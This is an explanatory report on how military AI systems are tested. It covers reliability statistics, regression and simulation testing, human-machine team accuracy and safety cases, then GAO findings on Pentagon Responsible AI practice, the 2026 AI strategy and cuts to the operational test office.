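Neither the directive nor the manual sets a number of trials. Statistics can supply one if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a system succeeds in each trial with probability R. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is Rⁿ. A tester wants a system that falls short of the required reliability to have little chance of passing by luck, so the tester sets that chance at 1 − C, where C is the confidence level:

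Rⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R).

Showing 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence takes 299 trials without a failure (ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1, rounded up). A system with a true reliability of 99 per cent or less would pass such a test at most one time in 20.

If the plan allows one failure, the tester also has to count the chance of passing with exactly one:

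Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

The smallest n that satisfies this for 99 per cent reliability is 473.

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. At one trial a day, 2,995 trials take more than eight years. To show that Patriot would mistake a friendly aircraft less than once in a million observations, testers would have needed about three million observations without an error, a test on the scale of the whole 2003 Iraq war.

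A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A system with a true reliability of 99.9 per cent, which fails at a tenth of the rate the requirement allows, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Under the 473-trial plan, its chance of rejection drops to about 8 per cent.

The tester has to choose the test plan before the trials begin. Suppose a programme plans 299 trials, has one failure, and extends the test to 473 trials without another. Under this rule, a system that is only 99 per cent reliable has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, because it has two chances to pass. The real confidence is about 92 per cent, although the test report would probably give it as 95.

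### When the formula does not apply

Software often does the same thing every time it receives the same input, so testers who repeat one scenario 299 times may have only one independent trial. With n = 1, the formula supports a reliability of just 5 per cent. Less extreme cases are common. Suppose testers run 300 trials across ten sites, and the software either passes every trial at a site or fails every one. They have only ten independent results, which support a reliability of 74 per cent instead of 99.

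Trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. Suppose a recogniser is 99 per cent reliable in summer and 70 per cent reliable in snow. It could pass 299 summer trials. If a fifth of its missions then take place in snow, its overall reliability is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 93 per cent, and it fails about seven times as often as the trials suggested. More summer trials would make the commander more confident in the 99 per cent figure without revealing the failures in snow.

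An enemy makes this worse because the formula treats R as a fixed property of the system, while in war R depends partly on what the enemy has found out about it.

### What a software update does to the evidence

Trials run before an update tested a version that is no longer in use, and how much they still count depends on what changed. If engineers rewrite a hand-coded display and can show that it has no connection to the firing logic, most of the old evidence about the firing logic still holds. Retraining a neural network, however, can change any part of its behaviour, and according to the manual, the same training data may produce different models on different runs.

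If a weapon is changed after initial operational testing, Directive 3000.09 requires further tests to confirm that critical safety features have not got worse. Some changes to how a weapon moves between operating states may require a new test of the whole system. But the armed forces must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct its faults, and retesting can delay those corrections. If a weapon got a new version every month and each version had to pass the 299-trial test from scratch, it would need 3,588 trials a year.

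Engineers usually compromise by running regression tests, which repeat old tests on the new version. These work best when engineers compare individual results as well as totals. Suppose the old version labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly and the new one labels 960 correctly. The new version may have corrected 30 errors and introduced 20. If all 20 new errors are buses mistaken for missile launchers, the new version is more dangerous despite its higher overall accuracy. Regression tests cannot find faults in situations that the old tests did not cover.

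Since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September that forbids the services to repeat a safety review of a counter-drone system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids a lot of duplicate work when the system is the same. But if the recogniser has been retrained, nobody knows whether the change created new risk until testers have tried the new version, so regression tests have to come before any decision to skip the review.

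### Simulation, designed experiments and the search for failures

A simulator can run 2,995 trials overnight and stage collisions that no safety officer would allow on a range, but it is useful only if it matches reality in the respects that matter. If a simulator predicts 99.9 per cent reliability, thirty successful live trials do not prove the prediction correct, because they support a claim of only about 90 per cent. Live trials can still show that a simulator is wrong, since three failures in 30 would be nearly impossible if the system were 99.9 per cent reliable.

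Engineers can learn more from each live trial by comparing its measurements, as well as its outcome, with the simulator's predictions. If the simulator predicts that a sensor will detect a truck at four kilometres and the sensor detects it only at two, even a single successful trial has revealed a serious error. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools instead of having each programme build its own. This would save money and allow more thorough validation. But an error in a shared model of, say, radar echoes from waves would mislead every programme that used it.

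In a designed experiment, testers choose conditions systematically. Suppose five factors, such as weather and viewing angle, each have four settings. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings from different factors. If the software fails whenever snow and a steep view occur together, it will fail in at least one of those trials. But the trials cover only a quarter of the combinations of any three factors, so they could easily miss a failure that occurs only when the lens is also wet. And because they give common and rare conditions equal weight, their success rate is not an estimate of reliability in use.

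Testers can go further by deliberately searching for failures, using everything they know about the system to break it. Fuzz testing, which the manual mentions, feeds software random and unexpected inputs. A team playing the enemy might paint trucks or forge radio messages. For safety, finding one failure is often more useful than hundreds of successes, because engineers can correct its cause. But if the search finds nothing, the system may be good or the testers may have lacked imagination, and there is no formula for determining which.

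### Testing the people and the machine together

Most of these systems have a human user, whose mistakes and corrections affect the result. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a system whose AI is 95 per cent reliable but whose users struggle to correct its errors. That system may do worse than one with 90 per cent reliable AI and better teamwork.

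The arithmetic is simple. Let a be the software's accuracy, c the share of its errors that people correct and o the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overrule. The team is right in

a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

of all cases. The values below are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Software accuracy (a) | 95% | 90% |
| Errors that people correct (c) | 20% | 80% |
| Correct outputs that people overrule (o) | 2% | 1% |
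| Team accuracy | 94.1% | 97.1% |

System A performs slightly worse with its users than the software does alone. They might correct few errors because the software shows a label without the image behind it, or because its mistakes look plausible. System B's users might see the evidence beside each label and have time to examine it. A buyer who compared only the software would choose A and get twice as many wrong answers as with B.

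Programmes often assume that a person will catch the machine's errors, but Helmer and colleagues write that the community does not effectively test this assumption. One obstacle is that AI may need thousands of trials, while testers of most systems can get tens of participants at best. If 24 of 30 crews catch a planted error, the estimate for c is 80 per cent, plus or minus roughly 14 percentage points. System B's team accuracy could then be between about 96 and 98.5 per cent.

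Testing each crew on more cases helps less than it seems to, because a careless crew will be careless repeatedly. It also takes time, since a crew using software that errs in 5 per cent of cases has to work through about 200 cases to meet ten errors. Testers could plant errors more often, but crews who meet one every few minutes become more suspicious than they would be on a quiet night watch. Simulated people cannot yet replace real crews. Helmer and colleagues judge that modelling people is "not currently achievable in any validated manner".

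It is better to start testing with operators early, while the display is still cheap to change. CNAS recommends placing operators with developers from the start of a programme and agreeing with them on what to measure, since technical scores for one part of a system may not predict how the whole system performs in operations. A trial with ten crews is enough to reveal a warning that nobody understands, although it is too small to show that a team is 99 per cent reliable.

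### Project Convergence in the Mojave Desert

In July 2026 the US Army took new drones and AI tools to Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, for ten days of mock combat called Project Convergence. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, summarised the Wall Street Journal's report on the exercise. The temperature neared 43°C. Servers overheated, batteries ran down and could not be recharged, and soldiers wrapped failing antennas in T-shirts soaked in ice water. A sergeant had to land an Anduril drone early because of the heat. In strong wind, operators lost control of drones, which flew behind rocky peaks and out of contact.

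None of these faults was in a learned model, so a test of the AI alone would have missed them. Suppose a mission needs software that works 99 per cent of the time, a server that works 95 per cent of the time, and a battery and a radio link that each work 90 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, the mission succeeds 76 per cent of the time (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90). Perfect software would raise this to 77 per cent. In a desert the failures are not independent, because heat can disable everything at once. The United States has fought several wars in similar heat, so these conditions belong in the domain of use.

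The soldiers' precautions also limited what the exercise could reveal. To save batteries and avoid losing aircraft, they launched drones only in certain periods and flew them for at most half their maximum endurance. Any fault that appears late in a long flight would have stayed hidden, as Patriot's clock error did when units restarted the system every few hours.

The AI tools considerably sped up intelligence analysis and target selection. But speed is easier to observe than accuracy, and the summary includes no error rate for the targets. It also includes no count of flights, so the exercise can't be used to calculate a reliability figure for any of the drones, and its value lies in the list of things to fix.

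### Fielding in stages

Staged fielding means giving a system to a few units under tight limits and widening its use as evidence accumulates. A drone boat might first patrol an empty stretch of water by day. After 59 missions without a failure, its owners could claim 95 per cent reliability for that task, and after 299, 99 per cent. Because these missions are actual use, they reflect operating conditions better than trials on a test range. The claim would not extend to a crowded strait at night, where the count would have to start again.

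The Pentagon seems to favour a bolder approach. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter from the heads of Project Agincourt, an initiative to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. According to the letter, "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers. Combat is a fair test of whether a drone reaches its target, but a poor way to learn about unintended engagements, which are rare, hard to confirm afterwards, and harm people who have not agreed to take part in a trial. The counter-drone memo's interim approvals raise a similar difficulty. Giving an approval an expiry date is a good idea if renewal requires new evidence, but without that requirement a system could stay in use indefinitely on the original evidence.

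### The safety case

No single test is enough, so someone has to explain how the different pieces of evidence fit together. A safety case is that explanation in writing, and its basic form has a claim, an argument and evidence. Here is an invented example for a drone boat like the one that capsized its towboat in 2025.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In harbour trials, a boat under tow will not injure the towboat's crew by starting its engine. |
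| Argument | The engine cannot start without current from the battery. A switch on the hull cuts the current, and the crew turns it off before attaching the towline. |
| Evidence | An inspection of the wiring; 299 varied attempts to start the engine with the switch off, all unsuccessful; 50 observed tows in which the crew remembered the switch every time. |

Setting the case out this way shows that the evidence is weakest for the crew. If the 299 attempts are independent, they support 99 per cent reliability for the switch, though a trial on a new boat would not reveal the effects of salt corrosion. The 50 tows support only 94 per cent reliability for the crew, so on this evidence crews might forget the switch in six tows out of 100. A test report giving only the 299 successes would have hidden this problem. The remedy is to change the design, for instance with a towing hook that turns the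 switch off automatically, which would also move the safeguard up the order of preference.

Britain relies on this kind of reasoning more than the United States does. British defence projects have long had to produce safety cases for hazardous equipment. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI, which covers governance, development and assurance (building justified confidence from evidence) over a system's whole life. Each major defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. JSP 936 does not set a universal pass mark, so each team must argue that its evidence is good enough for its particular use.

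This flexibility suits AI, because a summariser of maintenance logs and a missile seeker need very different evidence. It also demands a lot from whoever judges the argument. A reviewer can quickly check whether a team ran 299 trials, but needs expertise to recognise when those trials all tested the same thing.

### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes. A team whose job is to show that a system is safe will collect successful tests and explain away unfavorable ones. She would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, because people find more hazards when they look for them.

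In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this and missed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

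Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias exists with or without the document. An official who trusts a high test score is also looking for reassurance, but leaves no written argument for a critic to attack. A good safety case also lists the reasons each claim might be false and what the team did about them. In the towing example, it would have to mention salt corrosion and forgetful crews. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more practical, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would start by looking for dangers.

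The reply is persuasive only if the critic is independent and actually checks the case. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but the adviser supported its approval without checking it properly. The independent test data in Manual 5000.101 are a more practical protection, because a team cannot select favourable results from examples it has never seen. That protection depends on testers having the time and authority to use the data, and in 2025 the Pentagon made deep cuts to its operational test office. Teams can also write down in advance which result would make them withdraw a claim. For the drone boat, a single engine start with the switch off should be enough to withdraw it.

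## Whether the Pentagon applies its own safety practices

In October 2026, GAO, the congressional audit office that traced Patriot's clock error in 1992, reported on whether the Pentagon follows its own guidance on AI. The audit began in September 2024. Before it ended, the Pentagon had shrunk its operational test office and adopted an AI strategy that prioritises speed.

### How five principles became 64 tasks

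The Pentagon adopted its five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, but a principle such as "governable" sets no tasks or deadlines for a programme manager. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the audit published on 14 October, describes the guidance that followed. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense issued a memorandum with six "tenets" for Responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. They cover governance, users' trust in the systems, how the department develops and buys AI, the requirements it writes, cooperation with allies and industry, and the workforce.

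In 2022 an implementation plan, the Pathway, divided the tenets into 64 tasks and assigned them to particular offices. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides guidance and policy. The armed services, agencies and commands, which the Pentagon calls components, do most of the work and find their own staff for it.

The tenets were never binding rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, explains in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, that they come from a memo rather than a department instruction, so they are something the Pentagon "has signaled that should be implemented". Instructions are part of the department's permanent rules, as is Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. They set out who must do what and stay in force until somebody formally changes or cancels them. A memo is a letter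 from one official, which a later official can override with another.

The format is only part of the explanation, because the orders that cut the test office in 2025 and sped up AI adoption in 2026 were also memoranda. People acted on the first within days. Both orders set deadlines of days or months, and the secretary of defense backed them. No rule would stop a project for ignoring the 2021 tenets.

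### What GAO asked

GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the department's five armed services, three agencies (Defense Intelligence, National Geospatial-Intelligence and Defense Threat Reduction) and two commands (Special Operations and Cyber). The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Officials involved in the projects answered the questions, so the results are self-reported and don't measure how well any system performs.

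GAO warned against generalising from its small, selected sample. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the true number was higher, so the ten in the survey were less than 3 per cent of the total. In a random sample of ten, a result of three would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, but this sample was not random, so even that range is unjustified. If the components offered their best-run projects, the department is doing worse overall than the survey suggests. If GAO looked for risky projects, the department may be doing better.

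According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, although GAO updated its descriptions of the projects until March 2026. The survey answers therefore predate the January 2026 strategy and cannot show its effect on safety practice.

### What the ten officials answered

Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not. Finding hazards is the first job of safety engineering, so the six teams that found risks should not be counted as failures. It is hard to imagine a target recogniser or an AI agent with no operational risk, but some of the projects were at an early stage, as Czyz pointed out, so some of the four teams may not have looked yet.

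Four officials said that no requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets. This finding is more serious because contractors build to the requirements and testers check the result against them. If a drone is not required to recognise when it has left its domain of use, the contractor need not build that function and testers need not test it. These projects may still have had safety requirements, because *MIL-STD-882E* is older than the tenets and a project could follow it closely without mentioning Responsible AI.

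Of the ten officials, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and seven said someone would. Officials have a reason to reassure auditors, so the three who said they did not know are easier to believe than the others. Planning for monitoring is also hard to postpone, because it requires recording equipment and people to check the results. The Patriot missile system, for example, had no built-in recorder in the 1991 Gulf War.

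The results on governance were better. Every component had taken at least one step to apply that tenet to its project. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. At least two components therefore had a body, or plans for one, but had not begun to define its oversight activities.

The Marine Corps said in a written response that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the most dangerous work takes place. The Air Force said in its response that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Without that information, testers can't tell whether their test images were also in the training set.

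These survey answers all concern process. They are evidence about whether the department does what it said it would do, which is a narrower question than whether its AI is safe. A project could satisfy every tenet on paper and still produce software that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. Thorough testing is also possible in a project that ignores the tenets.

### Unfinished tasks and empty posts

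GAO's findings about the department's central office do not depend on the sample. In April 2026, four years after the department published the Pathway, CDAO records showed that 29 of its 64 tasks were incomplete. The count weights all tasks equally, but naming or hiring someone to lead a component's Responsible AI work, one of the first tasks completed, is much easier than building a test method.

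The CDAO's Responsible AI Division received authority for ten posts in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the CDAO was reorganising. In August 2025 the department had moved the CDAO under the research and engineering branch, so its head no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary.

The division also runs the Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to share methods and settle problems. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reported that the CDAO said the division had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. That work was useful, but the division had too few people to do both. Officials from four components said that during the gap they ran into problems that collaboration could have eased. The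 Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what other components were doing as it tried to set up its own governance.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had implemented neither by 22 October, which is unsurprising after eight days.

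The Pentagon's record on earlier recommendations gives better reason to doubt that agreement will lead to action. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out these recommendations, which ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* summarises. One was to state which organisations are responsible for collaboration on AI. Another was to put someone in charge of identifying the department's AI workforce and to set a timeline. GAO records that the Pentagon partly agreed on the timeline and planned in August 2024 to classify the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. The Pentagon had given GAO no further information by September 2025, and the recommendations were still open in May 2026.

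### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) commits to becoming an "AI-first" force and to accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend.

The strategy requires the CDAO to arrange for military users to get the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A company's ability to meet that schedule becomes a primary criterion for buying its models. The deadline applies mainly to generative AI, which Manual 5000.101 on operational testing does not cover.

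Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements". The strategy lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", along with contracting, hiring, data sharing and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a government network. Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's official account, *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

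The board cannot waive statutory requirements, which come from acts of Congress, such as the law that major weapons must undergo realistic operational testing before full production. Much of the testing in Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 rests on the department's own non-statutory rules, so the board could probably waive parts of it. It is unclear which testing rules, if any, the board has waived.

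The strategy's passage on "Responsible AI" calls for models without ideological "tuning" and without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. It does not mention testing, monitoring or disengagement. It does not cancel the 2021 tenets, but the CDAO must bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. The department is to judge projects by how fast they deploy, how much people use them and what they contribute to missions, and Hegseth did not order a separate count of errors or accidents.

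Whether 30 days is too short depends on what testers have ready. Suppose they want to measure how often analysts catch a new chatbot's mistakes in reading cargo manifests. If 30 analysts each work through 200 prepared cases at three minutes a case, the trial takes ten hours per analyst, or 300 hours in all. That fits into a month only if the cases, the analysts and a secure network are ready when the model comes out.

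War on the Rocks reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon expanded the list of AI companies approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each company releases a model every three months, testers will have 32 models a year to examine. Running the manifest trial on all of them would take 9,600 hours a year, the working time of about five people, and every other task would need its own trial. According to the article, the department relies on benchmarks supplied by vendors and has nobody who can independently evaluate generative AI on the necessary scale. The Responsible AI office began building clearer test procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. The White House memorandum of June 2026 called for reliable AI but did not name an office to ensure it.

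### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office oversees the armed services' test plans, evaluates the results and reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress, though it does not run most tests itself. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that this oversight exists because the people who built or manage a weapon may not tell a commander that they tested it badly.

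On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* reports that he cited a review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. It also reports that the reorganisation abolished the directorate for emerging technologies, while new cyber and space units grew faster than most others.

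GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. Each person still had more work, as the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two (265 ÷ 126 = 2.1) to almost four (173 ÷ 45 = 3.8), without counting the lost contractors.

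Staff told GAO that they had been given programmes outside their expertise and that the gap was greatest in electronic warfare. GAO found that the end of the contract also hampered oversight for about two months, because the contractor held the central store of test data, according to an August 2026 letter from Democratic members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). As of February 2026, the testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route designed to field weapons sooner. Its staff warned that the armed services might use that route to avoid tests.

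GAO concluded that the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". It also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it identified no weapon that had reached troops with a flaw the office missed because of the cuts. Such cases would probably be rare at first, because a weapon that escaped scrutiny in 2025 may not see combat for years.

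### The test reports disappear from public view

On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports to readers with a military identity card. The official reason, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), is that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American weapons.

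The danger is real because, although each report may reveal little, a reader can learn something useful by connecting a radar problem in one year with a delayed repair in another, and AI makes such connections easier to find. The argument is much stronger for future reports than for old ones, because any government that wanted the reports of the past 25 years has had plenty of time to download them.

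Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that the restriction conflicts with the 1983 law that created the office and with a 2011 law on publishing reports to Congress. In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense called it "suspicious" that the department had gutted the office before proposing a huge increase in spending, though his suspicion is not evidence of a motive. The restriction makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether the staff cuts have affected the quality of testing.

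### Does testing slow the armed forces down?

Hegseth argues that delay is itself dangerous. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. Soldiers who wait three years for a drone that detects ambushes face ambushes without it during that time, and an enemy that updates its software every week gains on a military that does so every year. An old model that has passed every test may also make more mistakes than an untested new one.

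The best evidence for this view concerns paperwork. War on the Rocks reports that a single security approval can take 12 to 18 months, by which time a commercial AI model is obsolete. The article criticizes the strategy but agrees that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. Earlier cases also show that delays can lead to deaths. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day too late, and F-16 pilots waited some 20 years for automatic ground collision avoidance, though testing caused neither delay. The strategy contains no estimate of how much time testing adds or how many lives faster fielding would save.

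Schmidt and Guertin (2025) make the opposing case in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. They were the last two directors of the test office before the cuts, so they have a professional interest in defending its tests. They argue that independent trials have repeatedly exposed critical flaws that demonstrations and contractors' reports missed, and that without such trials the flaws may appear only in combat. They add that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits nobody knows. The Pentagon once held the same view, and its 2022 Pathway presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption by overcoming hesitancy.

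Some of what users have done supports this. Special operations troops in Somalia disconnected the first version of Maven, and pilots switched off ground warnings that gave false alarms. But more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil within five months, despite the lack of mature procedures for testing generative AI. People avoid a tool when its errors are obvious or annoying. A chatbot's errors are often neither, so the greater danger is that people will trust untested ones, as the analyst in the Chinese ship case did. Schmidt and Guertin allow for both avoidance and trust.

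Critics sometimes use weak evidence too. War on the Rocks cites the HalluLens benchmark, in which AI models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Most of the models it tested in 2025 have since been replaced, so the figures are a poor guide to the models now arriving within 30 days. But the wide range shows how much models can differ, which is a good reason to test each one before analysts depend on it.

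Progress under the strategy has been slower than Hegseth planned. The department was supposed to demonstrate its seven priority AI projects by July 2026, but according to an article in War on the Rocks, it missed the deadline and has said nothing about their status. This suggests that testing rules were not the only obstacle. According to the article, the projects are short of engineers, computing power, usable data and people to evaluate the results, and waiving the rules does not fix those shortages.

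The two sides disagree less about how to test than about how much to test. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when a programme is first planned, test in repeated short rounds, use digital models of weapons and keep asking users for their views. Testing this way should find faults while they are still cheap to fix, and it answers the complaint that testing comes late and delays programmes. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By the following August, according to the letter from members of Congress, it had addressed none of them.

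Neither side can show how much testing delays programmes or how many failures it prevents, because nobody has published the figures. The Barrier Removal Board is well placed to collect them. For each testing rule it waives, it could record how many days the waiver saved, which test the programme skipped, and what faults users found over the following year. If systems with waivers were no worse than the others, Hegseth would have evidence for his strategy, which it now lacks.
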